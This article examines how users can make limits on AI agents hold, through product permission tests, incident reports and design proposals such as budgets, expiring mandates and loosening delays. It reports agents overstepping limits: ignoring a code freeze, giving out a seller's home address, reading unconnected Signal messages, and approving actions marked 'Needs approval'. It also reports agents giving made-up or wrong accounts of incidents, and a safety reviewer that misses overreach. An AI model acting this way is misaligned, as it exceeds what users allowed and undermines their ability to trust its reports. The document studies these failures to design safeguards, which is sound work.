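Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company would automatically separate the development database from the live one and add a mode in which the agent could discuss and plan without changing anything. With the databases separate, an agent that ignores a freeze can still wreck the development database, but it can't reach the customers' records.

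### The address

The third case is harder to classify. In September 2026, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let Meta's new agent, Muse, handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) reports that within a day, without Robb's knowledge, Muse had agreed on a price with a buyer, given out Robb's home address and arranged a pickup. When the buyer arrived late at night, Muse sent the message "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, again without his knowledge.

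None of the accounts of the case mentions a rule against sharing the address. Shortly after the incident, while Meta was still investigating, Sood (2026) reported in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that it was unclear whether Muse had overstepped its permissions or acted on authorisation it already had.

Muse had more than a written instruction to restrain it. Meta said at launch that the agent would ask before sensitive actions such as sending mail or buying something (Gear Live, 2026). Muse works inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer in Meta's data centres, and a separate program called Sentinel checks whatever leaves that machine. Sentinel looks for an existing policy that authorises the action, according to SiliconANGLE.

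The address could have got out either because Sentinel failed to recognise a home address in a chat message as sensitive, or because Robb gave Muse a permission broad enough to cover the message. In the second case, the enforcement worked as designed and the limit was too loose. A buyer collecting a keyboard needs to know where to go, so permission to "arrange the sale" could reasonably include sharing the address. Robb presumably wanted Muse to check with him first, but that permission doesn't make this clear.

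Robb and the buyer made amends, and Meta contacted him to discuss what had gone wrong. Sataua doesn't mention any change to the product as a result.

### Why a sentence in the conversation is weak

A language model works from its context, the text it receives before it produces each reply. An agent's context contains the user's instructions alongside emails, web pages and the results of earlier tool calls. Michael and Roesner point out that agents unavoidably mix up instructions and data, so any text that arrives after a limit can affect whether the agent follows it.

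Some of the text that competes with a written limit comes from the user. For example, a user might write "never send" in January and "sort out the dentist today" in March. The model then has to decide whether the second message makes an exception to the first, and the user may not learn what it decided until the dentist replies to a message it sent. Other competing text comes from strangers, whose emails may contain instructions.

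Long tasks create a separate problem. A model can take in only so much text at once, so an agent that works for weeks has to drop or condense old material. A summary of its progress tends to list what it has done, such as reading 300 emails and marking 40 as junk, so it may be especially likely to omit a prohibition such as "don't delete anything yet."

One case can't show how often agents lose instructions this way, and an average rate of obedience could also be misleading. Suppose an agent follows an instruction 99% of the time, independently for each email. Over 200 emails, it has about a 13% chance (0.99²⁰⁰) of making no mistakes, but it would typically delete only about two emails wrongly. Another agent might obey perfectly in 99 sessions out of 100 and lose the instruction at the start of the other one. Both would score 99% in a test, but the second could delete everything in an inbox.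 Yue's experience looks much more like the second agent's failure, which is also harder to detect by checking a sample of the agent's work.

Finally, a written limit does little to restrain an agent that interprets it too generously in good faith, because the model under the limit is also the one interpreting it. In one incident Anthropic logged, a user asked Claude to "cancel my job", meaning a task running on a shared group of computers. The agent looked through the running jobs, chose the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it might have belonged to someone else. Anthropic calls such behaviour "overeager", because the agent is trying to help but goes beyond what the user would approve.

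Written instructions are still useful for wishes that no settings menu covers, such as "don't sound annoyed with my landlord", where a misjudgement might do little harm, but they're a poor way to protect anything the user can't get back.

### Five products tested by hand

If a written instruction is too weak to bind an agent, the user can try a product setting. Michael and Roesner tested whether settings work as their labels suggest in five commercial agents: the Claude chatbot, Anthropic's desktop agent Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat and agent modes, and Codex. They ran the tests on new accounts in late May and early June 2026. Where a product had permissions to grant, they granted a few, such as access to a test Gmail account or a folder, and gave the agent tasks under each setting. They then withdrew the permissions and checked whether the agent could still use them.

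The Claude chatbot let users set each permission to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". Michael and Roesner selected "Needs approval" for creating email drafts, but Claude created a draft without asking. The browser's log showed that the software had marked the action as needing no approval. When they asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. They reproduced the behaviour at least three times in June and July, and concluded that a model sometimes approves actions on the user's behalf without telling them.

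The harm here was slight, since a draft isn't sent to anyone and the researchers had asked for an email. But the "Needs approval" label was wrong, because an action could also go ahead if a model judged that the user had already agreed, and users couldn't turn this off. The only stricter setting, "Blocked", would also have stopped the drafts they wanted. The wrong label matters because people rely heavily on the middle option, with "ask" making up more than four-fifths of the rules people wrote in Yan's experiment.

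Michael and Roesner found no way within Claude Cowork to revoke its access to a folder once a user had let it read or delete files there. A new session started without the permission, but the old session stayed in the app's history and still had the permission if reopened, despite an on-screen warning that suggested otherwise. As far as they could tell, the only permanent remedies were the computer's own access controls, where available, or uninstalling the app.

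Users can tighten a limit only if the software lets them. Cowork's prompt let users grant access with one click, but to withdraw it they had to remove the program. A good commitment device does nearly the reverse, making limits hard to loosen and easy to tighten.

In ChatGPT's chat mode, users had to approve every action that came under a permission policy, and Michael and Roesner found no way to approve anything in advance. In agent mode, where ChatGPT controls a browser on OpenAI's computers, they found no permissions to set, so limits set in chat mode did not apply there. The agent opened Gmail without asking, although ChatGPT had to ask first in chat mode.

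Codex was the most transparent about automated review. Automated review was off by default, and users who turned it on could turn it off at any time. But it applied to every tool in the session, so users couldn't let it approve file edits without also letting it approve emails.

Some of these findings may be out of date. OpenAI's help page on app permissions includes an option that allows everything, so ChatGPT users now seem able to approve actions in advance. Michael and Roesner reported the "Needs approval" behaviour to Anthropic on 2 July, and they mention no fix for it or for the folder permission. Anthropic has since begun making automated review the default in most of its other Claude apps, so for many customers, approval by a model is now the stated default rather than a hidden exception to a different setting.

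Researchers have designed stricter systems. Of the 21 proposals that Michael and Roesner surveyed, 12 enforce limits with ordinary program code or by asking the user, without leaving the decision to a model. Only one relies on the agent to comply. Eleven define their rules in a mathematically precise form, but none proves that the software enforcing the rules works correctly.

An ordinary user would want to write a plain sentence and have software enforce it predictably, but this combination seems to be the hardest to achieve. Only two of the six proposals that accept plain sentences enforce the resulting rules deterministically, meaning that the same action always gets the same answer. Five others predict a policy from the task instead of asking the user for one. That saves effort, but a predicted policy can't serve as a commitment because the user hasn't decided anything.

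### What users can fix in advance

Meta modelled Muse on OpenClaw, according to the Reuters launch report, but gave it many more controls than Yue had. Users choose which apps Muse can connect to and how much access it has to each. Gear Live reports that Muse keeps a record of its actions, and that purchases go through a payment service that issues single-use card numbers, so the agent never receives the user's real card number.

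The firmest rule covers spending. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) reports that when Muse reached Britain in November, Meta said every purchase needs separate approval, even if the user has connected the shop and saved a payment method. If there are no exceptions, users can't give Muse a standing "allow" for buying things. The rule would then restrain the user as well as the agent, although the user didn't choose it and can still approve each purchase without thinking. Because the rule applies only to purchases, it wouldn't have helped Robb, who was selling.

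*As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026) describes a gap in per-app settings as well. Muse reminded a Meta employee to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, although she had never connected Signal to Muse. Reuters worked with staff at Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, to test whether this could happen to others. On an Android phone and an Apple laptop, Muse retrieved the text of Signal messages using broad permissions the user had granted during setup.

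Meta called the cases "isolated incidents" and said that Muse can reach other apps only through permissions users explicitly grant. That is compatible with what Reuters found, because a person can agree to a device-wide permission on the first day without realising that it includes an app they would never have connected. Their list of connected apps would then be accurate but not show everything the agent could read.

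Reuters reviewed more than two dozen internal posts about unwanted behaviour, but people had downloaded Muse more than 10 million times. The posts show that these failures happen, but they don't show how common they are.

The device's operating system can enforce limits that the agent's maker doesn't control. A columnist accused Muse of reading his private messages on a Mac, which Meta disputed. In *Muse privacy and trust*, the developer Reece (2026) then tested whether his own app could open the computer's message database. It couldn't, because macOS blocks access unless the user has granted the app a particular permission. The test makes that route unlikely, but it doesn't rule out access through another permission, and Reuters later showed that a different one could expose messages. In the week of the Reuters report, Apple changed its operating system to give people more control over what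 agents do with their data.

Reece adds that Muse made up its first explanation of how it got the columnist's messages. The Replit agent was also wrong when it told Lemkin that he couldn't restore his data. An agent's own account of an incident is therefore unreliable evidence of which limit failed. A record written by separate software is much better evidence, provided it covers every route the agent can use.

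OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, let users stop sharing memories between the agent and ChatGPT. Sataua reports that turning sharing off doesn't delete what the agent has already received, though users can ask OpenAI to delete personal information. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, says that any agent with access to a credit card account can read the whole transaction history in seconds, and that withdrawing access later won't undo this. A limit on reading therefore has to be in place before the agent connects, whereas a spending limit set late can still prevent future purchases.

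Coding agents offer the most detailed settings. In Claude Code, users can write "never" rules for particular tools, commands, files or websites. They can also add to the automated reviewer's instructions by listing systems to trust, more kinds of action to block, and exceptions. The reviewer has more than twenty default blocking rules against actions such as mass deletion and sending private data to outsiders.

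A "never" rule for a specific command blocks that command every time, but it doesn't cover other commands with the same effect. An instruction to the reviewer can cover every command with that effect, provided the reviewer recognises it. The rule is usually the better choice when the user can name the exact action, and the instruction is usually better when they can only describe the result they want to prevent.

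### How often automated enforcement fails

Moving a limit from the conversation to a separate reviewer solves part of the problem, because the reviewer isn't responsible for finishing the task and can check every action. But it still has to interpret what the user meant, and Anthropic has measured how often it gets this wrong.

Anthropic tested its reviewer on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its own staff and on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped. The fast filter alone missed 6.6% of the overreach and blocked 8.5% of the ordinary calls, or about 850. Adding the slower reasoning stage cut the blocked ordinary calls to 0.4%, or about 40, but raised the missed overreach to 17%. On 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data out, adding that stage raised misses from 1.8% to 5.7%.

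So the 17% is partly a product decision. A reviewer that raised a false alarm on one action in twelve would have missed fewer than half as many cases of overreach. Most people probably wouldn't accept that many false alarms for routine programming, but they might for an agent that holds their bank details.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the reviewer took that as approval for the new one. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the reviewer's instructions, but each version's drawbacks outweighed its benefits.

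This kind of error is a particular problem for someone trying to keep a limit, because the reviewer could treat every exception they grant as evidence for the next one. If they approve one email to a plumber, the reviewer may take that as approval for a second. The agent's permissions would then keep expanding even though the user hadn't widened them.

Anthropic also tried a version that saw only the agent's actions, not the user's messages. It missed less overreach than the other versions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

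The 17% figure rests on only 52 cases, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they leave out overreach that nobody noticed. The figure is also for a version of the reviewer that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older model. In Anthropic's later test with paid testers, the reviewer missed only 11% of the planted commands, but those commands were clearly dangerous, and the user hadn't said anything that resembled permission.

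If an agent oversteps ten times in a year and the reviewer misses each case with a 17% probability, independently of the others, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.83¹⁰, or about 84%. Whether that is acceptable depends on the worst thing the agent could do with its access. Anthropic says that switching to automated review is "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action by hand.

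Yan measured a different kind of interpretation, in which a model decides which tools a rule applies to. A user who writes "never delete anything" doesn't know the names of all the tools that can delete. Yan built a program that sits between the agent and its tools, reads each tool's name, description and list of inputs, and labels what the tool can do. It then applies the user's rules based on those labels.

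Three people independently labelled 120 tools to provide the correct answers. When Yan simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action, the program missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the rest. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced missed blocks to 11% but raised wrongful blocks to 7%. The improvement was small because only 3 of the 120 tools had a confidence score low enough to trigger a question. Most of the mistakes involved tools that scored above that threshold.

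Yan deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so the error rate for everyday tools may be lower. But the test used honest descriptions, and a malicious tool could have a misleading one. Yan concludes that the program isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary by itself.

The "never" rules in Yan's experiment with 35 rule-writers held every time, but that experiment didn't use this program. Yan had decided in advance which of the four categories, if any, each of the 18 actions belonged to. The result therefore shows that software can enforce a "never" rule once someone has specified which actions the rule covers, while the 14% is how often a model gets that coverage wrong.

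Anthropic's reviewer judges each action separately, so it may miss a deletion today and catch a similar one tomorrow. Yan's program instead labels each tool once and stores the label. If it wrongly labels a calendar tool as unable to delete, a "never delete" rule won't block any of that tool's deletions. But the user can find this kind of mistake by reading the labels before relying on the rule.

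## Interface designs that could make a limit last

Software can consistently block an action that someone has specified, but most of the rules people wrote in Yan's experiment were "ask" rules, which specify very little. For a limit to last, the user has to decide something in advance, and that decision has to be hard to reverse on impulse. Most designs that researchers and companies have proposed meet only one of these requirements, and several restrain the agent but not the user.

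### Narrow rules with one-time exceptions

A user could replace a single "ask" rule for all email with narrower rules, such as "allow confirmations to the dentist" and "never send attachments to strangers". A separate program checks each action against these rules. When it blocks something the user wants, the user can approve that one action without changing the rule. Yan suggests such exceptions, and suggests that software detect repeated approvals for one recipient and offer an "allow" rule for that recipient alone.

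Narrow rules address the problem of broad categories, which made "ask" attractive, and some evidence from agents supports them. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes ConLeash, a program that sits between an agent and its tools. When the agent tries to search for a price list, ConLeash lets the user allow searches of that file or of its folder. If the agent later tries to search the whole home directory, ConLeash prompts the user again. Users can also write bans in plain language at any point, and no "allow" rule overrides them. ConLeash tracks data between steps, so a ban on sending private files to outsiders still works after the agent has compressed them into an archive.

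In a benchmark of 984 recorded tasks, ConLeash let through 98.3% of harmless actions and caught 99.4% of those that exceeded what the user had allowed. In 50 real sessions, it caught 278 of 291 such excessive actions. Of 16 people who tried both ConLeash and ordinary permission prompts, 15 preferred ConLeash. Participants chose "always allow" 3.5 times as often when the permission was narrow, which suggests people will decide future cases in advance if the rule is specific enough. But they also ended up with more standing permissions, and the study was too short to show whether those stay narrow.

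Repeated exceptions can make a rule ineffective. A user who releases one email every day no longer has a "never" rule in practice, and each ConLeash prompt also gives the user the option of widening the agent's permissions. A running count, such as "fourth exception this month", would at least make the pattern visible.

### A preview of how often "ask" will interrupt

Before a user saves an "ask" rule, the product could show a few actions that would trigger it and estimate how many prompts to expect. The user could then keep the rule or choose a firmer one. Yan proposes this because "ask" looks like a cautious compromise but postpones the decision to a moment when the user may be busy.

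Yan didn't test a preview, but the experiment's data show what one might contain. The 114 "ask" rules produced 381 prompts in a single simulated day, or more than three per rule. At that rate, someone with four "ask" rules would face about 13 prompts a day and 400 a month. (The simulated day was unusually full, so a real preview should use the person's own activity.)

A user who sees "400 prompts a month" may choose "allow", which stops the interruptions just as well as "never". The preview should therefore also list what each alternative would have let through or blocked. This would work better after a week of use, because on the first day there is no activity to list.

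### A wait before loosening

With a loosening delay, the software shows when a wider permission will start, for example the next day, and the user can cancel the request before then. If the user doesn't cancel, the permission starts without a second confirmation, because asking again would bring back the temptation.

Making users wait before they can loosen a limit targets present bias directly, but the evidence for such delays comes from phones and gambling sites, where nobody has isolated the effect of a particular waiting time. Among agents, ConLeash comes closest to the other half of the design, which lets users tighten limits freely. Its users can add a ban whenever they like, but it doesn't delay loosening.

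A wait for new permissions might lead users to request them early, just in case, and end up with wider limits than they would have had without the wait. Cancelling any new permission that goes unused for a week would reduce this. The agent also has to be blocked from the request page, or it could file the request itself.

A waiting period can also block something urgent. In *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci, Caballero and colleagues list the ability to delegate without undue delay among seven features that people rely on when they share access in everyday life. A one-day delay seems short for a standing permission to send mail but far too long for one reply to a plumber, so the delay should apply to standing rules, and single urgent actions should have another route.

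### Permissions that expire

Expiry removes old permissions that a user keeps meaning to review. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for purchases by agents, applies this to payments. Google donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops such standards. AP2 relies on mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what an agent may buy and how it may pay.

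AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes a user who wants two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, for no more than $1,000. The agent states its interpretation of the request. The user approves the conditions, for instance with a fingerprint, on a screen run by ordinary code with no language model. This creates an "open" mandate, which contains the conditions and a key identifying the agent, so another agent can't use it. When the agent finds tickets, it signs a "closed" mandate for that exact purchase. The company that supplies the payment details compares the two mandates and releases the details only if the purchase meets the conditions.

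AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* recommends keeping an open mandate valid only as long as the agent needs to finish the task. A sample mandate in the documentation lasts one hour. But Bucci and colleagues note that a permission that expires too soon stops an agent from acting regularly on the user's behalf. A permission for tickets might need to last a day, and one for a subscription might need to last a year.

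AP2 shows that engineers can build expiring limits, but not that users keep them. In July, the software company Lumar (2026) listed AP2 as in early pilots, with no verified third-party use in production. Evidence about how people respond to expiry comes from open banking and Android. The main weakness of expiring limits is that people can renew them by reflex.

### Budgets that count everything

AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines a cumulative budget, which keeps the running total needed to enforce a $50 monthly cap. A user can combine it with a range for each payment, a list of allowed sellers, a maximum number of payments, and start and end dates. The budget doesn't reset during the mandate, so a user who wants a monthly cap would sign a new mandate each month.

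A good budget also counts money the agent has promised but not yet paid. Dakota, a payments vendor, includes scheduled payments in its totals and tracks both a cap for each payee and an overall cap. If the cap is $25 per payee and $50 overall, three $20 payments to different sellers would each stay within the payee cap, but the third would bring the total to $60 and exceed the overall cap.

The same kind of limit can apply to messages and deletions. A cap of 20 deletions a day would have stopped Yue's agent after 20 emails instead of more than 200, whether or not the agent still had her instruction. AP2 covers only payments, so the email provider or another program outside the agent would have to count the deletions.

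Agent payment systems already contain cumulative budgets, but there is no direct evidence on whether they help users keep a limit. These budgets can also fail to restrain the agent in several ways. For example, the vendor FARIGATE makes software that checks mandates, and according to its documentation, the software records AP2's budget and recurrence limits but doesn't yet enforce them. A user could sign a $50 limit and find it in the records, but nothing would stop the agent from spending more.

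The check also needs the true amount. *Janus: Evidence-Before-Effect Sagas* (2026), unrelated to Brigham and colleagues' *Janus*, tested a fixed check on loan approvals. The check refused every request whose declared amount was over the limit, 20 in the first set and 21 in the second. It paid four other requests in the first set and three in the second because their declared amounts were lower than the amounts actually requested. AP2 reduces this risk by tying each payment to a checkout signed by the seller.

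Unclear units can also change a limit's value. AP2's page specifies payment ranges in cents but gives 100.50 as an example, and it doesn't state a unit for the budget. If a user's software writes $50 as 5000 cents and the checker reads the number as dollars, the limit becomes $5,000.

A mandate restrains the agent much more than the user, who can sign a second one whenever the first runs out. A card company could change that by accepting a mandate that raises the total only if its start date is at least a day after the signature date. AP2 has fields for both dates but doesn't require a gap between them.

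### Approving a whole plan

The user can also approve a complete plan before the agent starts. The agent lists its steps, the user edits them, and the software permits only those steps. Any departure needs a new approval. This replaces many routine prompts with one decision that may deserve attention, and it lets the user see how the steps combine.

Wang, Li and Tian (2026) suggest in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that software look for ambiguities in a task before work begins, when the user is already thinking about the task. The user also isn't yet waiting for a result, so they are less tempted to approve a request just to get one.

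The evidence involves AI agents but is indirect. Claude Code users reject far more plans than permission prompts, though often for reasons unrelated to permissions. Participants in Zhou and colleagues' study preferred checks during a task to a single check at the end. This supports checking earlier, but not relying on a single check at the start.

A plan binds the agent only if software can compare it with what the agent does. AP2 does this for shopping. A mandate might call for one pair of shoes, red or blue, and one pair of a particular sock. A basket with both the red and the blue shoes fails the check, and so does one without the socks. An instruction like "Sort things out with the plumber" is too vague to check this way. Making the plan more detailed helps until the agent learns something new, and then the user has to approve changes again. Each plan also covers only one task, so it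 can't restrain what the user approves next month.

### A second key-holder

Companies already separate the person who uses an agent from the person who controls its limits. With Claude Code's managed settings, for example, an administrator writes a policy, the software on each employee's computer loads it, and the policy overrides the employee's own settings. An employee who needs more access has to ask the administrator.

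Requiring a second person to approve changes would stop users from reversing their own settings alone, but the direct evidence that this works as a commitment device comes from studies in other fields, such as the Philippine savings trial. No study appears to have tested whether private users would choose managed settings for themselves.

A private user could ask a friend to approve requests for wider permissions. The friend would need to see the request, but not the user's mail. A card company could also enforce a spending limit, because it can refuse a payment whichever agent requests it. Bucci and colleagues note that consumers and small businesses sometimes outsource the checking of permissions to a trusted party, so a paid service could approve requests too. A managed policy on the user's own computer is less useful, because the person who administers the computer can usually remove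 it.

A friend chosen as key-holder, whose approval is needed to widen a limit, may be asleep, give in too easily or fall out with the user. A controlling partner could abuse the role. The key-holder should therefore be able only to refuse a wider limit, not to widen it alone or stop the user from tightening it. The arrangement should also end on a set date.

### Time to undo

Software can wait ten minutes before sending an email so the user can cancel it, and it can keep deleted files in a recovery folder for a month. Yan proposes a short countdown for reversible actions, and Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems make it clearer which actions users can reverse. Neither study tested an undo window.

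Undo mainly helps with an agent's mistakes and a user's hasty approvals, but it also changes how much a user should allow. In the earlier example, a grant saved 8 units of effort and caused 10 units of later harm. If undo prevented 6 of those units of harm, the grant would be worth making, with a net gain of 4. An undo window therefore does more to reduce the need for a limit than to strengthen one.

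An undo window does nothing if the user isn't watching, and its countdown treats silence as consent. Someone who approves an email and goes to bed has no more protection than they would without the window. It also can't reverse an agent's reading of a bank statement.

### Reviewing everything at once

Every three months, the product could list every permission with the date the user granted it and when the agent last used it. The user would choose what to keep, and everything else would lapse. A user who has approved ten harmless-looking permissions one at a time could then judge them together. Wang and colleagues also suggest notifying users when their accumulated "always allow" choices have significantly increased what an agent can do.

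Current products make narrowing an agent's permissions harder than it should be. Widening them often takes one click on a prompt, while narrowing them means finding the right menu. Wang and colleagues examined 21 products and found a way to narrow permissions in only two, OpenClaw and the programming tool Cursor, which does it through an administrator policy. That count seems too low, since Claude Code users can delete saved rules.

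Deleting a permission may not remove the access it granted. *AC4A* (2026) describes an access-control system for agents in which permissions can overlap, so a user might delete one for October's calendar without noticing that another still covers the same month. A review should therefore show what the agent can still do after each deletion. When the system refuses an action, it shows the user which permission to add. This helps fix real mistakes, but it also turns each refusal into a suggestion to widen the limit.

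No study appears to have tested such reviews with agents. Users might postpone them or choose "keep all", so lapsing should be the default.

### Comparing the designs

| Design | Effect on the agent | Effect on the user's later choices | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow rules with exceptions | Strong if software enforces them | Weak, unless exceptions are scarce | Exceptions become routine |
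| Preview of "ask" | None directly | Encourages a firm decision | May encourage "allow" |
| Loosening delay | None directly | Strong against impulses | Blocks urgent requests |
| Expiry | Strong after the end date | Moderate | Renewal by reflex |
| Cumulative budget | Strong if the count is right | Weak alone | User can sign another |
| Whole-plan approval | Depends on how exact the plan is | Weak | Tasks change |
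| Second key-holder | Depends on the enforcement | Strong | Absence, pressure or abuse |
| Undo window | Limits some damage | Weak | Some actions are permanent |
| Periodic review | None until the user acts | Moderate | User keeps everything |

The ratings are judgments based on the mechanisms and evidence above, not measurements. Given these ratings, combining designs seems better than using one alone, because the designs that most strongly restrain the user don't restrain the agent without outside enforcement, and a budget that stops the agent can be easy for the user to replace.

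### The email account and the card

The user in the earlier story wrote, "read and draft, never send; spend at most $50 a month." A full design could start at the email account, which would let the assistant read and draft but not send. Services don't always divide access this finely. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Authorising Autonomous Agents at Scale* explains that access tokens often let an app act as the user instead of granting it a narrow permission.

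Each month, the user would sign a mandate limiting card spending to $50, and the card company would track the total. Any expansion of a standing permission would take effect a day after the request. A friend could waive that wait for one payment after seeing the bill. All permissions would lapse every three months unless the user renewed them, and between reviews the user could raise the budget by at most 20% and permit only one new kind of email. These figures are illustrative, and no study has tested the combination.

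The trivial exception is the subscription that renews at $54. The card company refuses the assistant's payment, but the user can pay the bill themselves in a minute. If the new price is permanent, they can instead raise the budget to $60, starting the next day. Either step takes the user a little time, and the extra $4 doesn't raise the budget by default.

Suppose a pipe bursts at night, and a plumber wants an immediate reply and a $300 deposit. The user can send the assistant's draft reply themselves and pay the deposit with their own card. Because the limit restricts only the assistant, it is much easier to tolerate than a locked savings account. It causes real trouble only when the user is unreachable, perhaps on a flight. The friend could then approve one payment to that plumber, for that amount, on a mandate that expires in an hour. This works only if the user gave the friend that power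 in advance, as an exception to the rule that a key-holder can't widen a limit alone.

If the friend is asleep too, the design fails and the water keeps running. A user who worries about this could sign a mandate in advance that lets the agent pay a named plumber once, up to $300. Naming the plumber matters because an attacker could also send an urgent email about a burst pipe.

The slow series of requests, which Bucci and colleagues call "authority creep", is harder to stop. A one-day wait does little, since each request may look just as sensible the next day. AP2's budget check doesn't detect the pattern, because it counts payments under one mandate and doesn't track growth from one mandate to the next.

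The cap on increases accounts for most of the design's effect. In the original story, the budget went from $50 to $120 in eight weeks. Under the full design, it could rise to $60 before the first review, then to $72, $86.40, $103.68 and about $124 in later quarters. It would take at least a year to pass $120, and the user would see the original $50 beside the current figure at each review. The user could also let the agent send appointment confirmations in the first quarter, but not most routine mail. Withholding all access to "send" would then block the confirmations too, so a separate program would have to hold that access and release only the confirmations.

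If the assistant turns out to be excellent, the user loses months of useful help. They could reduce this loss by writing down on the first day what record would justify a faster increase, such as 50 drafts in a row that needed no important changes.

### Switching to another agent

A user who dislikes the wait can connect a different agent in a few minutes. Dutch gamblers opened extra accounts after their deposit limits tightened, and users of AI agents have no reason to be more patient. Evasion can leave the user less safe than a looser limit would have. Bucci and colleagues argue that when a system forbids people from passing on access, people share passwords or relay requests through someone who already has access. This makes it harder to tell who did what, and often impossible to withdraw one person's access without changing everyone's.

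The best reply is to have the resource itself enforce the limit. If the email provider and the card company do this, a second agent faces the same restrictions as the first. Users could still hand over their password or use another card, but the limit only has to make getting around it troublesome enough. In the earlier example, a friction of about 3 units was enough to deter every grant the user would later regret. Finding another card or moving one's correspondence to a new email address may be that much trouble, while installing another app probably isn't.

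### Being refused by one's own software

People may abandon a product that blocks what they want to do. Wang and colleagues argue that blocking legitimate actions without explanation erodes trust. They offer this as a reason companies haven't deployed some automatic defences, but don't present it as a measured effect. In the small ConLeash study, by contrast, nearly all participants preferred a system in which no "allow" rule can override a ban, though they had no deadline of their own to meet.

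Users will find a refusal easier to accept if the screen repeats the limit they set, shows the date they set it and offers an alternative, such as opening the draft so they can send it themselves. The lock should also be optional and easy to try for a month. Some users will still leave, which may be the right decision for those who expect to learn quickly about a new agent.

### Continuous control

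Researchers and standards writers usually want users to stay in control throughout. AP2's documentation calls the user "the ultimate authority", and Wang and colleagues want people to have the final word on what an agent may do. A binding limit seems to take away some of that control.

Much of the conflict disappears if only loosening a limit requires a wait, because the user can still stop a misbehaving agent at once. Some conflict remains because the safer action sometimes needs more access, such as letting an agent cancel a fraudulent booking before midnight. In many such cases, but not all, the user can use the emergency route or act without the agent.

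A user who wants a lasting limit can make an arrangement with a bank or a friend, who can refuse a later request to change it. An instruction to the assistant can't bind the user in this way, because a principal, the person for whom an agent acts, can normally widen the agent's authority at will, and the assistant has no standing to refuse. The user keeps that authority under such an arrangement, just as a company that requires two signatures on large payments can still make them but has decided in advance how to do so.

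A user's earlier preference is not automatically the right one, as Strotz pointed out. A lock is easier to defend when it expires, covers few permissions, and delays a decision rather than forbidding it permanently. A user who still wants the wider permission after a day or at the next review can have it.

### What the provider gains

An AI company may have little interest in helping its customers restrict its product. Caro-Burnett's *Delegation and Oversight* (2026) models a profit-seeking provider that sells products with different prices, ceilings on autonomy, and interfaces for directing and overseeing the AI. This provider offers users who gain more from delegating both a higher ceiling and a richer interface, which can include permission settings and activity logs.

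The AI in the model can also be too willing to act. Suppose that doing a task personally is worth 1 to the user and perfect delegation is worth 1.5, but the AI's expected errors reduce that by 0.8, to 0.7. The user should then keep the task. The AI offers to continue because it considers the 0.7 but not the 1 that the user gives up by delegating. The user may accept because they don't know how reliable the AI is on this task.

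Caro-Burnett also scored 35 products and deployments with help from ChatGPT. The correlation between autonomy and interface richness was 0.55 overall and 0.90 among the 14 general-purpose commercial products. The sample was hand-picked, so the result is only suggestive, but it fits the model. A cautious user who wants detailed permission controls may have to buy a product built to do a lot without asking. The model doesn't cover users who change their minds, so it can't be used to determine whether a provider would profit from offering a lock.

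Having a bank, an email service or an operating system enforce the limit reduces the conflict of interest, provided the company that runs it is independent of the agent's provider. AP2 lets one company fill every role in a transaction, and one of its versions lets the agent's provider sign mandates with its own key after the user consents. A user would then depend on the same company to sell the agent, record the limit and enforce it. A regulator could require a delay before users can loosen a limit, as Britain's Gambling Commission does for deposit limits.

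A credible limit might also bring in customers for providers. Few people in Accenture's survey would let an agent complete purchases by itself within set limits. Some of the others might connect a card if they believed that neither they nor the agent could raise the limit before morning, even if they changed their minds late at night.
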